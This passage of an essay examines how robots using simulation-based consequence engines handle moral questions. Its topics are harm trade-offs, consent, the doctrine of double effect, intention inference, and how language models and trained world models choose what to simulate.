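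Whether the robot makes people safer on average depends on how often its predictions are right. For illustration, treat the danger scores as amounts of harm that can be added up. Each intervention costs the person 4, and each fall costs her 10. Suppose that the engine predicts 100 falls and that, without the robot, *n* of them would really have happened. If every intervention succeeds, the totals are:

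With the robot: 100 × 4 = 400

Without the robot: n × 10

The robot reduces total harm only if *n* is greater than 40. If 70 out of 100 people would have noticed the hole in time, the robot does more harm than it prevents, even though it stops everyone.

A designer can improve this balance without improving the predictions. If the robot stops half a metre away, as the NAO did, and the inconvenience to the person counts as 0.5 instead of 4, only six of the 100 predicted falls need to be real for it to do more good than harm. A spoken warning might inconvenience her even less. It is therefore reasonable to hope that a well-designed engine will make a robot safer overall. Winfield goes further and ends his chapter confident that such a robot would be "demonstrably safer", but demonstrating it would require tests with people, including many who are not in danger.

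### When a small model is enough

A robot does not have to model everything. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that its model of a person need only be as complex as the robot and its task require, and they point to robots that already use such models. One is a shopping assistant that predicts when to approach a customer. Another is RIBA, a nursing robot that does not need to predict what a patient will do elsewhere, and uses a model of the human body to estimate how comfortable she is while it lifts her out of bed.

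A robot often doesn't need to be able to consider every fact in the world, because a designer who knows the task can make a short, nearly complete list of relevant objects. The simulator then deals with all their possible arrangements. In a warehouse closed to visitors, the designer can even change the surroundings to fit the model, for example by forbidding loose boards.

The reply is harder to combine with Vanderelst and Winfield's other reason for using simulation. In the preprint, they recommend their layer mainly for robots that interact with people, because people are so variable that no designer can prepare a robot for every condition. Simulation helps with some of that variety, since the same model applies whatever side a person approaches from and however fast. But it doesn't help if the person does something the model can't represent, such as laying a board over a hole or climbing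 over the robot.

The robot also cannot tell when it has left the setting its model was made for. A lifting robot whose model covers only the patient's body will calculate her comfort just as precisely when a tube connects her arm to a drip stand. A nurse would notice the tube before lifting her. The designers can add tubes to the model, and in a hospital they can ask the nurses what else the model is missing.

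Vanderelst and Winfield also count driverless cars among the machines with limited areas of application. A car has few actions to choose from, and the rules of the road are written down. But it may meet far more kinds of object than it has actions, because anything carried on a lorry can fall onto the road.

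## What does a simulation of moving bodies leave out morally?

A simulator that models people as moving bodies can predict where they will end up and who will collide with whom. These predictions don't show whether the person near the hole knows it is there, or whether she has told the robot to keep away. They also don't show whether the robot hurts somebody as a means of saving her or as a side effect. Each of these facts can change what the robot ought to do. Extra simulations can help with the last one, because it concerns causes, but the robot usually has to find out what people know and want in another way.

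### Autonomy, consent and privacy

Dennis and Fisher accept that simulation can predict risks to safety, but think it is not an effective way to establish risks to free will and autonomy. Suppose two people approach the hole along the same line at the same speed. One hasn't noticed it, and the other is a firefighter who intends to climb down and has told the robot to let her pass. The simulator predicts the same path for both, so the evaluation rule selects the same collision. This rescues the first person but overrides a decision that was the firefighter's to make.

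Their example of a woman smoking at home raises the same difficulty. A good enough simulator could predict how smoke spreads through her living room, and a medical model could estimate the damage to her lungs, but neither would show whether she accepts the risk. Dennis and Fisher therefore suggest that a robot may have to find out what people want, and how strongly, before it can decide whether to intervene.

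The robot may not have time for a conversation when a person is walking toward a hole, but it could still call out a warning and watch whether she slows down. If there isn't time even for that, stopping her is a reasonable default, because a firefighter who meant to climb down would be delayed by only a minute, whereas a fall can't be undone. That argument doesn't apply to the smoker, since the robot has plenty of time to ask her.

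A person's answer may not settle the matter either. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* describes a program that advises nurses when a patient refuses an antibiotic that could save their life. If the patient may not have foreseen the consequences of refusing, the program gives the refusal less weight and advises the nurse to try again. To apply this rule, somebody has to judge what the patient understood.

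Dennis and Fisher similarly think that simulating how information flows might be enough to determine privacy risks on social media, but probably not in small groups such as families and health workers. A likely reason is that averages are informative about a large network, while the risk in a family depends on individual facts. If a robot mentions a patient's new tablets in front of her daughter, it may do no harm or it may reveal an illness the patient was hiding, even though the three are in the same positions in both cases.

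### Two rescues with the same scores

Predicted outcomes also leave out how a harm contributes to a rescue. Suppose the person is walking towards the hole and a bystander is standing nearby. In one version, the robot can save her by shutting a gate, but it has to knock the bystander aside to get there. In the other version there is no gate, and the robot saves her by knocking the bystander into her path, so that she stops. Using the earlier danger scores, with 4 for a collision:

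| | Shutting the gate | Using the bystander as an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to the person | 0 | 0 |
| Danger to the bystander | 4 | 4 |
| Danger to the robot | 0 | 0 |
| Would the rescue work if the bystander weren't there? | Yes | No |

Many people would find the second rescue harder to justify, because the robot uses the bystander as a tool. An evaluation rule that receives only the three scores will rate both rescues the same, however accurate the scores are.

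The *doctrine of double effect* is a long-studied principle for actions that have both good and bad effects, and it treats the two rescues differently. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, allow such an action if it meets these conditions:

1. The action is not forbidden.
2. The good it does exceeds the bad by more than a set amount, γ.
3. The agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones.
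4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in a situation that requires the action.

Both rescues meet the first condition, unless an engineer has banned all pushing. Each prevents a harm of 10 and causes one of 4, so both meet the second if γ is less than 6. The third is harder to apply to a robot. In Winfield's robots, the closest thing to an intention is the evaluation rule, which favors low danger for people, so the robot isn't trying to hurt anyone. Shutting the gate meets the fourth condition, but using the bystander as an obstacle does not. Both rescues meet the fifth in a loose sense, because if there were no hole, the robot would have no reason to touch the bystander.

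The original hole scene is harder to classify because the robot bumps into the same person it saves. If the bad effect is the bump, the doctrine forbids it as a means to the rescue, but if it is the bruise, it is only a side effect, since she would have stopped just as well without one. The verdict therefore depends on whether the engineer scores the bump or the bruise as a 4.

Surgeons also hurt people to help them, and the patient's consent normally makes this acceptable. None of the five conditions mentions consent, so an engineer would have to include it in the first one, for example by forbidding the robot to touch anyone who has refused.

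A utilitarian could object that the bystander's bruise hurts equally in both rescues. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reply that the doctrine fits how people actually judge. They cite a large study in which participants' choices in a series of dilemmas followed the doctrine, whatever their background. They also cite an experiment in which people judged a dilemma differently when a robot acted, so the doctrine may not apply unchanged to robots.

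The weight people give to intentions also varies. *Mental states* (Kupfer, 2026) reviews evidence that it depends on, among other things, whether people are judging wrongness, blame or punishment, whether they are under time pressure, and what culture they belong to. The law also gives intentions less weight than usual under strict liability. An engineer who adds intentions to a robot's evaluation rule must therefore decide how much they count.

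### How logic represents a means

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalise the first four conditions in the *deontic cognitive event calculus*. This logic extends the event calculus with operators such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. For example, **I**(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends at time t for φ to hold.

They define a means by deletion. A bad effect is a means to a later good effect if the good effect no longer follows once the reasoner deletes every formula that mentions the people or things involved in the bad one. (The printed formula keeps only those formulas instead of deleting them, which must be a slip, because the accompanying text describes the test correctly.)

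They tried this on two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can push that person in front of the trolley, which stops it and kills him. They scored each death as −1 and set γ to 0.5. Both actions pass the second condition, since one death instead of two is a gain of 1.

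The scenarios differed only on the fourth condition. If the reasoner deletes the third person, switching the trolley still saves the other two, but in the push scenario there is no one left to push, so the two die. The program therefore allowed the switch and rejected the push.

For the switch, simulating the scene with and without the action took about 1.7 seconds and the check on means took another 0.49 seconds, so evaluating one action took about 2.2 seconds. The e-pucks' laptop simulated 30 actions in half a second, but it didn't check means.

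The program's designers had to write 39 formulas for the first scenario and 38 for the second, covering, for example, how a trolley moves and what actions leave unchanged. They also supplied the score for a death and the obligation to save the two people. From this obligation, the prover derived that the agent intends to save them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred the agent to derive the obligation from more basic premises. The formalisation cannot represent uncertainty, such as a 70% chance that the person will notice the hole.

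They argue that intentions have to be supplied separately from utilities. In their example, two self-driving cars have the same utilities and available actions, and each must hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only its action violates the doctrine. They add that utilities alone don't reveal intentions, because a person may value winning a million dollars without intending to win it if she thinks it is out of reach. An engineer who wants to check a machine against the doctrine therefore needs access to its intentions and prohibitions. If the machine is a black box, she can only ask it what it intends and hope that the report is honest. Winfield's robots are easy to inspect because she can read their evaluation rules.

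*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) reports that Bringsjord's group has also used the same calculus to model virtue ethics and *akrasia*, or giving in to a temptation to act against one's moral principles. This partly answers Winfield's doubt about virtue ethics, although a formal model of virtue is still far from a working robot.

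HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a project by Felix Lindner, Martin Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel, represents actions and their consequences as a graph. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* explains that each ethical principle is a logical formula, which the program checks against the graph to decide whether to permit an action. This lets engineers apply several moral theories to the same case.

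A causal graph shows the difference between the two rescues. When the robot shuts the gate, one arrow runs from its movement to the bystander's fall, and a separate chain runs through the gate to the rescued person's safety. When the robot uses the bystander as an obstacle, the only chain to the rescued person's safety runs through the bystander's fall. But someone has to draw the graph beforehand, and the robot can't update it with new information. A simulator can calculate what follows from wherever people are standing, but it doesn't produce a graph.

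### Running the rescue without the bystander

A consequence engine could apply the deletion test without a theorem prover. After predicting that an action will save one person and hurt another, it could remove the second person from the simulation and run the action again. The harm was a side effect if the first person is still safe, and a means if she is not.

The extra computation would be modest, since usually only a few actions would need a second run. Even if all 30 of the e-puck's actions hurt one bystander each, the engine would need 60 simulations instead of 30, so it could still consider 15 actions per cycle.

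People seem to make similar comparisons when they judge causes. Gerstenberg reports in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment* that participants' judgments differed dramatically between situations where the same thing happened but what would have happened otherwise was different.

The test has at least two weaknesses. One arises when the robot pushes two bystanders into the person's path and either would have been enough to stop her. Removing either one alone still leaves her safe, so the test classifies both harms as side effects.

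It also fails when the robot hurts the person it is saving, because removing her from the simulator leaves nobody to rescue. If the engineer described the good effect as "she is safe", it disappears with her, and the bump counts as a means. If the engineer described it as "she is not in the hole", it remains true, and the bump counts as a side effect. In Winfield's hole scene, both effects involve the same object, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition stops being intuitive in such cases.

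### Working out what somebody intends

Intentions can also change how people judge an action. In an example from Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), you raise your hand and hit someone who has suddenly stood up. People may blame you more if you meant to hit them than if you only wanted to answer a question.

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, propose a way to calculate which effects an agent intends. They draw the decision as an *influence diagram*, which has nodes for choices, states of the world and utilities, and arrows from causes to effects. An effect is part of the intention if removing its node from the diagram would change the agent's best choice. The intention is the smallest set of nodes whose removal would change that choice.

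Suppose an agent diverts a trolley from five people to a side track, where it kills one. If you remove the one person's death from the diagram, she still diverts the trolley, so she doesn't intend the death. If you remove the five people's survival, she has no reason to act, so she intends their survival.

In a variant, the side track loops back towards the five people, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the loop. The model implies that the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. People also judge this action less permissible than the ordinary diversion, which a count of lives can't explain. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues convert the number of lives saved minus the number lost into a permissibility score between 0 and 1. In both cases the number is 5 − 1 = 4, which gives:

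1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × 4)) ≈ 0.77

Their alternative formula uses the probability, p, that the agent intended harm:

1 / (1 + exp(−7((1 − p) − 0.7)))

Permissibility is about 0.80 if p is 0.1 and about 0.01 if p is 0.9. A third model takes a weighted average of the two scores.

This method also handles the hole scene better than deleting the person does. The robot would still block her path if the bruise were removed from its calculation, but it would have no reason to if the fall were removed. So it intends to stop her but not to bruise her.

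An observer usually has to infer what the agent wants. If someone diverts a trolley away from one stranger and towards two, people rate this as highly impermissible and infer that she meant to kill the two. If the person she saves is her brother, they rate it as permissible and infer that she values her family more than strangers. The model reproduces this reasoning by testing many combinations of desires and social norms and keeping those that would have led to the observed action.

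Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the model only qualitatively with published findings on the ordinary and looped tracks. They also ran a large behavioural study that varied the location, number and identity of the people. This work is good evidence that a formal model can represent intentions, but they drew the diagrams by hand. If they had combined "hit" and "killed" into a single node, the model would have implied that the agent on the loop intended the man's death.

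They also devised a case with two switches. The first diverts the trolley from one person towards five, and the second sends it down an empty track. They expected people to accept the first step because the agent intends to take the second. The e-pucks' engine never simulated two steps in sequence, so it would have rejected the first step as dangerous.

### Moral judgments from simulated pushes

The best evidence that physics can carry moral information comes from *Moral dynamics* (Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, 2021), which models moral judgment as a combination of intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. In this model, an observer infers from an action what the agent was thinking and what role the action played in causing the outcome.

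Their animations have three characters: an agent, a patient and a fireball. The fireball burns the patient, who cannot see it, but doesn't hurt the agent, who can. In some animations, for example, the agent pushes the patient into the fireball. An early draft by Sosa and colleagues explains the central idea. A rational agent makes an effort only if it expects a reward worth more than the effort costs. So if an agent works hard to harm somebody, it probably wanted the harm very much, and people should judge it more harshly. A physics engine generates the scenes, and the model adds up the force that the agent uses to bring about the harm:

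judgment ∝ c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(a_T)

Here c(aₜ) is the cost of the agent's action at time t.

In the first experiment, 46 participants watched 11 pairs of animations and chose the worse one in each. They picked the animation with more effort 79% of the time, but in one pair only 26% did.

In the second experiment, 83 participants watched 17 animations. About half of the participants rated effort and the rest rated badness. The effort calculated by the physics engine had a correlation of 0.91 with the effort ratings, which had a correlation of 0.90 with the badness ratings. The correlation between calculated effort and badness was lower, at 0.72. A much simpler measure, whether the agent was moving at all, had a correlation of 0.92 with badness.

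The third experiment had 233 participants, of whom the researchers excluded 24 for failing an attention check, and 20 animations. It separated badness from responsibility:

| What the model used | Correlation with badness | Correlation with responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings of effort | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| People's ratings of causation | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Causation therefore added a lot to predictions of responsibility but almost nothing to predictions of badness. Sosa and colleagues also tested an alternative model based on eight visual features, such as distance and contact. In the second experiment, it predicted judgments about as well as effort and causation did. In the third, it correlated just as strongly with the average ratings but predicted individual judgments less well.

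These results show that a simulation of forces contains more moral information than a list of final positions. But the highest correlations depend on people's own ratings of effort, which a robot would not have. The model also counts only effort that serves the harm and ignores, for example, any running in circles beforehand, so somebody must already have decided which movements serve the harm. The designers specified that the agent can see the fireball and the patient can't. We would judge a push very differently if the agent didn't know about the fireball, even though the forces would be the same.

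The experiments also tested how observers judge an action after seeing it, whereas a robot must choose one beforehand. A robot could use a model of how observers judge actions to predict how people would judge each of its options. That might help it avoid frightening people, but an action can look bad and still be right. For example, a passer-by who hasn't noticed the hole will just see a robot run into someone, even if it did so to keep that person from falling in.

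### A model of what she knows and wants

A richer model of the person could include her internal states as well as her position. The nursing robot RIBA already estimates how comfortable a patient is, but comfort depends largely on how the robot holds her body. Her knowledge and desires depend much less on her posture.

The robot could try to infer these states from how she moves, much as Kleiman-Weiner's observers infer desires from actions. Suppose it considers three explanations for why someone on a building site is walking towards a hole. The designer gives each a starting probability and estimates how likely such a person would be to keep walking straight until she is one metre from the edge. When the robot sees her do this, it can update the probabilities with Bayes' rule. The numbers here are invented:

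| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of walking straight to this point | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has seen the hole and will turn aside | 60% | 10% | 13% |
| She hasn't seen the hole | 30% | 100% | 65% |
| She intends to climb down | 10% | 100% | 22% |

Her movement is useful evidence that she won't turn aside, but it doesn't help the robot decide between the other two explanations, because both predict the same path. The second is still three times as likely as the third, as it was before she moved. A better simulation of walking wouldn't change this.

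The robot would need other evidence, such as the direction of the woman's gaze or a harness around her waist. The designer would have to build a detector for each kind of evidence and estimate how often it appears under each explanation. The designer would also need different starting probabilities for a building site and a shopping street. It would be simpler for the robot to ask the woman whether she has seen the hole, if it has a second to spare and can understand the answer.

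## Can a machine choose for itself what to simulate?

In the robots described so far, a designer decided in advance what went into the simulator. Researchers have tried two ways of letting the machine decide. One is to have it pick out a few facts in each new situation and build a small model from them. The other is to train the simulator on data, so that it learns which details to keep. Both can bring in facts that no designer listed, but someone still has to specify what the model is for, and that determines much of what counts as relevant.

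### Specialists that compete

Fodor held that any fact might bear on a decision and concluded that computation could not explain how people manage to decide. In *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, Shanahan and Baars (2005) reply that he pictured a single central process examining facts one at a time. They propose instead that many specialist processes run at once, each detecting one kind of thing. A process that detects something competes for access to a shared "global workspace", which broadcasts the winner's information to all the others. Baars had developed this design as a theory of consciousness.

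Their example is an inkblot that looks like an elephant. A serial reasoner would check whether it is a face, then a butterfly, and so on until it reached elephants. In a global workspace, a process that constantly checks for elephant shapes responds to the blot without that search. In the hole scene, one process might detect a flat surface where the hole used to be. Its broadcast would reach the process that predicts falls, which could then drop its prediction.

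Searching a large store of facts can be fast if the robot has a specific item to look up. Finding one fact among a billion in a sorted index takes about 30 comparisons (log₂ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 30). Analogies are harder to find, because the useful memory may come from an unrelated subject. One program that Shanahan and Baars discuss, MAC/FAC ("many are called, few are chosen"), compares the current case with every stored case using a quick, crude test, then examines the best matches closely. If each stored case has its own processor, the search time does not increase as the memory grows.

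This is a good answer to the claim that the search must take too long, but it does less to explain how a specialist's finding comes to count as important. Shanahan and Baars suggest that each process could rate its own relevance, with the highest rating winning. In a robot, an engineer would have to set or train those ratings, deciding, for example, whether "the person has shouted at me to stop" outranks "the person is about to fall". If she built no process that recognises a safety harness, the robot would not detect one.

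### How much is a fact worth?

Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, give relevance a price. They imagine everything a person knows about causes as one enormous network, with a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. Using the whole network would take too long. The *causal frame problem* is how to choose a smaller part of it that is accurate enough for the task and cheap enough to use. Their answer is to choose the submodel P* that minimises this sum:

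KL(P ‖ P*) + c(P*)

Here P is the full model, and c(P*) is a penalty for using the submodel, such as a fixed amount for each variable. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far the submodel's probabilities for the question at hand are from the full model's.

In one of their examples, you see Mary wearing cycling gloves and want to know whether she has her bicycle with her. She may be going cycling, or she may have lost her usual gloves. Suppose each has a 50% chance beforehand, and either would certainly make her wear cycling gloves. If she is going cycling, she certainly has the bicycle. There is also a 5% chance that she wears the gloves for no reason in the model, and a 5% chance that she has the bicycle without going cycling.

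With both explanations in the model, the chance that she is going cycling is:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05)) ≈ 0.656

The chance that she has her bicycle is therefore 0.656 + 0.344 × 0.05 ≈ 67.3%. If you leave out the lost gloves, the same calculation gives 95.5%. That is a large error, but it may not matter. Suppose you have to guess yes or no, and you do so by imagining one case at random from your model. You would guess correctly this often:

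Full model: 0.673² + 0.327² ≈ 56.0%

Smaller model: 0.673 × 0.955 + 0.327 × 0.045 ≈ 65.7%

The smaller model does better because its exaggerated confidence makes you pick the likelier answer more often. Someone who worked out the exact probabilities would guess "yes" with either model and be right 67.3% of the time. But the exaggeration matters for a robot that intervenes only when it is at least 90% sure, because it would intervene if it used the smaller model but not if it used the full one.

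Even an infinite model can be reduced to a few variables. For example, today's air pressure depends on yesterday's, which depends on the previous day's, and so on indefinitely. Icard and Goodman applied a penalty of 0.02 bits for each day included in the model and found that the best model never had more than three days, however strongly each day's weather depended on the last.

Icard and Goodman also use their theory to explain why people often overlook alternative causes, and why they do this much more when predicting an effect than when diagnosing a cause. In a simple three-variable network, ignoring the alternative cause produces an average error of 0.357 bits in prediction. In diagnosis the error is 1.740 bits, if the effect has a 1% chance of happening without any cause in the model. So people seem to ignore alternatives more often where this causes less error, although Icard and Goodman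 acknowledge that people also neglect them when the resulting mistake is serious.

A robot near the hole has to diagnose why the person is walking straight ahead, as well as predict what will happen. In the earlier example with three explanations, the robot put the chance that she hadn't seen the hole at 65%. If it had left out the possibility that she intended to climb down, the figure would have been 83%, and it would have been more likely to stop her.

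Icard and Goodman call their analysis a "god's eye" view. The formula measures a submodel's error against the full model, so applying it requires the computation the submodel was meant to avoid. They leave open how a mind finds a good submodel when it needs one, and *The Causal Frame Problem* (2017) approaches the same problem in terms of algorithms. Icard and Goodman do mention one clue, which is that people tend to add a new cause when they meet an apparent contradiction. Similarly, if a robot predicted a fall and the person walked safely across, it could look for something missing from its model, such as a board. But if it stops everyone who approaches, it will never see a crossing that contradicts its prediction.

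The formula also starts from a question that somebody has already chosen. The submodel should omit any variable that doesn't affect the answer, given what the robot has observed. If the question is where a person will be in ten seconds, and her speed and heading are enough to predict this, the best submodel omits whether she told the robot to keep away. Her instruction becomes relevant only if the question is whether the robot ought to stop her.

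### Which obstacles people notice

Experiments suggest that people do simplify problems in roughly this way. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call a simplified version of a task a *construal*. It contains only some of the task's causes and effects. Suppose you plan to pull a coffee table across the living room, and your construal includes the table but not the couch behind you. The plan works perfectly in your head, and then you back into the couch. Ho and colleagues therefore judge a construal by how well its plan works in the real room:

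value of a construal = utility of its plan in the real task − number of effects it includes

They tested this with mazes on a computer screen. In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven blue obstacles, and then rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. People were more aware of the obstacles that the best construal would include. All the obstacles were in plain view, so the difference was in what people attended to.

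Ho and colleagues tested whether people simply remember whatever is close to their route by designing mazes in which an obstacle far from the best route still mattered for choosing it. After each maze, 78 people were asked which of two obstacles had been there. The theory predicted their accuracy and confidence, even after the researchers allowed for the answers of two control groups, one that looked at the same patterns without planning and one that followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" through the maze. In another version, people had to move the mouse over hidden obstacles to reveal them, and they tended to check the ones that were useful according to the theory.

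This is strong evidence that planning affects what people notice. But to find the best construal, the researchers' program tried every possible set of obstacles, planned a route for each and tested it in the full maze. There are 2⁷ = 128 sets with seven obstacles and more than a billion with 30. Ho and colleagues do not claim that people search this way, and they leave how people find good construals to later research.

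The hole scene shows why a shortcut is hard to find. We can use the earlier danger scores for the person, 10 for a fall and 4 for a collision, and add a penalty of 1 for each effect in the robot's model. If the model contains nothing the robot could do to help, we assume the robot stands still.

| Effects in the model | What the robot does | Value if the hole is open | Value if a sound board covers it |
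|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stands still | −10 | 0 |
| The hole | Stands still | −10 − 1 = −11 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| The hole, and that blocking her path stops her | Bumps into her | −4 − 2 = −6 | −4 − 2 = −6 |
| Both of these, and whether a board covers the hole | Bumps into her only if the hole is open | −4 − 3 = −7 | 0 − 3 = −3 |

When the hole is open, the third model is the best. A robot that added one effect at a time, keeping each only if it improved the score, would never reach that model. Adding the hole alone makes the score worse, because knowing about the hole is useless without knowing how to prevent a fall. When a board covers the hole, the best model is the empty one, but the robot can find that out only by considering the board.

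It might use a probability instead. With these numbers, adding the board to the third model is worthwhile only if the chance of a board is above 25%. If the penalty for each effect is 0.1 instead of 1, the threshold falls to 2.5%. So somebody has to estimate how often people cover holes and decide how much computing time avoiding a collision is worth. In the mazes, the experimenters had settled such questions by giving everyone a goal and a penalty for each step.

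### Letting a language model write the simulator

In a maze, people can see everything that could matter. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, study situations in which nobody has listed in advance what could matter. They use a language model to propose what might matter, based on general knowledge it learned from text. A *probabilistic program*, which is a simulation with random choices in it, then computes what follows.

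For each new story, their system goes through five steps:

1. The language model translates the observations and questions into code, with placeholders for anything not yet defined.
2. It writes down background knowledge in ordinary English, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster.
3. It lists which variables depend on which others.
4. It writes a program that defines them all.
5. A standard algorithm runs the program many times, discards the runs that contradict the observations, and counts the answers in the rest.

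In the first three steps, the language model also scores several candidates, and the system keeps the best. In the fourth step, the system checks only that the program runs, so a program can pass even if it leaves out something important.

The stories were about athletes in tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons, and people judged things such as how strong an athlete was or who would win the next match. In the first experiment, with 78 participants, the stories explained how strength and effort determined the results. In the second, with 80, participants had to supply most of that explanation themselves. For the third, the researchers asked 20 people to invent details that would change their predictions, then asked another 20 to judge nine stories containing those details.

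One of these details was that an athlete had just had an energy drink, so the system wrote a rule that multiplied the athlete's pulling strength by 1.3. For another athlete, who had pulled a shoulder muscle, it multiplied strength by 0.7. The language model guessed both numbers. No designer had specified that energy drinks or shoulders mattered, whereas the e-puck's simulator could not take a board into account without a designer specifying it.

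The system's judgments were closer to people's than those of the same language model without a simulator, whether that model answered directly or reasoned in writing first. The difference was largest in the third experiment. Wong and colleagues noticed that the language model on its own tended to give surprising results too much weight. After a fast runner lost once to a slower one, it sometimes rated the slower runner as faster, despite the results of all the other races. With the simulator, the system balanced the surprising result against everything else the simulator contained.

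This is the most direct attempt to solve the relevance problem so far, but the evidence has limits. The third experiment had few participants, and the human judgments were noisy. Far stronger language models now exist than the one used, Llama-3.1-70B, and Wong and colleagues expect that better models would do better both alone and inside the system. They also measured agreement with people, who make mistakes, whereas a robot needs to be right about whether the person will fall even when most people would get it wrong.

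Suppose a robot had such a system and received this description: "A woman in a harness is walking towards a hole. A workman has just put something over it." The language model might well propose variables for whether a rope holds her, whether the cover is strong enough, and whether she means to climb down. An engineer thinking about holes and positions had thought of none of these. If the description left out the harness, however, the language model would be unlikely to propose a variable for the rope. In a robot with a camera, what counts as relevant would therefore depend partly on the program that describes the scene.

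The designer also keeps more influence than it might seem. The system handled time badly at first. It could not properly represent an injury that slowed an athlete only in later matches until the researchers gave it an example of how to encode the order of events. It needed the same concept to represent that the woman told the robot to keep away *before* she knew the cover was weak. More generally, the programs followed the examples in the researchers' instructions too closely, and the system struggled to invent new building blocks.

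Speed is another obstacle, since the e-puck had only half a second for all its computation. If only 1% of the simulated runs fit the observations, the system needs 100,000 runs to keep 1,000. In their third experiment, Wong and colleagues halved the number of runs they kept because the more complex programs took so long.

Other researchers use language models to write simulators for planning. *Agent2World* (2025) turns a description in ordinary language into a program with three parts: the predicates that can be true or false, the available actions, and a function that gives the next state for each state and action. In the hole example, an engineer wrote all three. If the description mentioned a cover, a language model might add a predicate for it.

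A machine can also start from interaction instead of a text. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments whose rules the machine has to work out as it goes. *OPINE-World* (2026) builds world models in code for it and directs exploration first towards "ontology errors", which are mistakes about what kinds of things the world contains. The missing board is one such error. Trial and error is safe in a game, but a robot shouldn't find out whether a cover is strong by letting someone walk on it. Researchers also question how much the explicit simulator contributes, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) examines this on the same benchmark.

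### What a trained simulator keeps

Engineers can train a simulator on recordings, from which it learns how things behave, instead of writing a new one for each case. It can't learn everything from the recordings, so it keeps only some details. Which details it keeps depends on its *training objective*, the quantity it is trained to predict as accurately as possible.

| What the model learns to predict | What training favours | A detail it could lose near the hole |
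|---|---|---|
| The next image | Anything that covers many pixels | A thin safety rope |
| Rewards, values and good actions | Anything that changes the score | The person's refusal of help, if the score ignores it |
| Abstract features of the next video frame | Anything that follows predictably from what came before | A quick glance at the hole |

A model that reconstructs images seems the safest choice, because it tries to keep everything visible. But it typically gives every pixel the same weight. Take an image of 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, in which a rope covers 20 pixels and a wall covers 5,000. The average squared error is:

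Rope missing, each of its pixels wrong by 1: 20 × 1² / 10,000 = 0.002

Wall slightly too dark, by 0.1: 5,000 × 0.1² / 10,000 = 0.005

Training would penalise the wrong shade of wall two and a half times as much as the missing rope, even though the rope may keep a person alive. The colour of the walls was Dennett's example of a fact a robot ought to ignore.

MuZero, a game-playing program, avoids this problem. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced it and reported superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go. MuZero turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, and predicts how each action would change that state. It is trained to predict only three things: the immediate reward, the value of the position (such as who will win) and the policy, meaning which moves are good. It isn't trained to reproduce the board or screen.

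In the notation of *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), a function g takes a hidden state z and an action a and returns the next hidden state and the reward u:

(z′, u) = g(z, a)

If the colour of the walls never affects rewards, values or good moves, nothing in MuZero's training makes its model keep information about it. MuZero can then ignore the colour, as a physics engine can, without first listing it as irrelevant.

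In the tasks it was built for, MuZero seems to lose little useful information by not learning to reconstruct what it observes. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports an experiment in which the program also had to learn this reconstruction. Its model became slightly more accurate, but its behaviour didn't change qualitatively.

The rules of a game define the score completely, though, and morality has no such rules. Suppose a designer trained a rescue robot in this way, with the earlier danger scores as penalties. The firefighter who has refused help and the person who hasn't noticed the hole walk the same way, so each of the robot's actions leads to the same penalties in both cases. The training objective therefore doesn't reward the model for distinguishing them, and the model may give both situations the same hidden state. A penalty for overriding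 a refusal would change this, but the designer would then have decided that refusals matter, just as if she had written a rule.

V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, predicts abstract features of the video, a middle course between predicting pixels and predicting scores. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that the model's developers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video to teach it how a robot's actions change the scene. It could then plan movements for real robot arms without training on the particular task. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a network with 300 million parameters that predicts the features of the next frame from an action and the previous states. The robot uses these predictions to plan, act and plan again, much as the e-puck did twice a second.

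According to the survey, such a model learns which aspects of the future are "predictable and relevant". Training can test whether an aspect is predictable, but has no independent measure of whether it is relevant. How leaves flicker in the wind is hard to predict and usually safe to leave out. Whether the person will glance down at the hole is also hard to predict, and a glance lasts only a moment, but it may be the best evidence that she has seen the danger. A model trained on features may still represent the glance, but the training doesn't ensure that it will.

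The survey also reports that V-JEPA 2 had a recall of 39.7 when it could make five guesses at the next action in videos of people working in kitchens. The survey describes this as state of the art. The result is impressive for a task with so many possible answers, but a rescue robot would need to predict more accurately before it ran into someone because of a prediction.

### Outside the training data

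A physics engine applies the same laws to a case it has never met. A trained model may have learned the law, or it may have learned a pattern that fits its examples and fails elsewhere. Suppose people who notice the hole slow down at 2 m/s². Their stopping distance is v²/4, so it is 0.25 m at 1 m/s and 1 m at 2 m/s. A model trained only on walkers within this range could settle on a straight line instead:

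distance = 0.75v − 0.5

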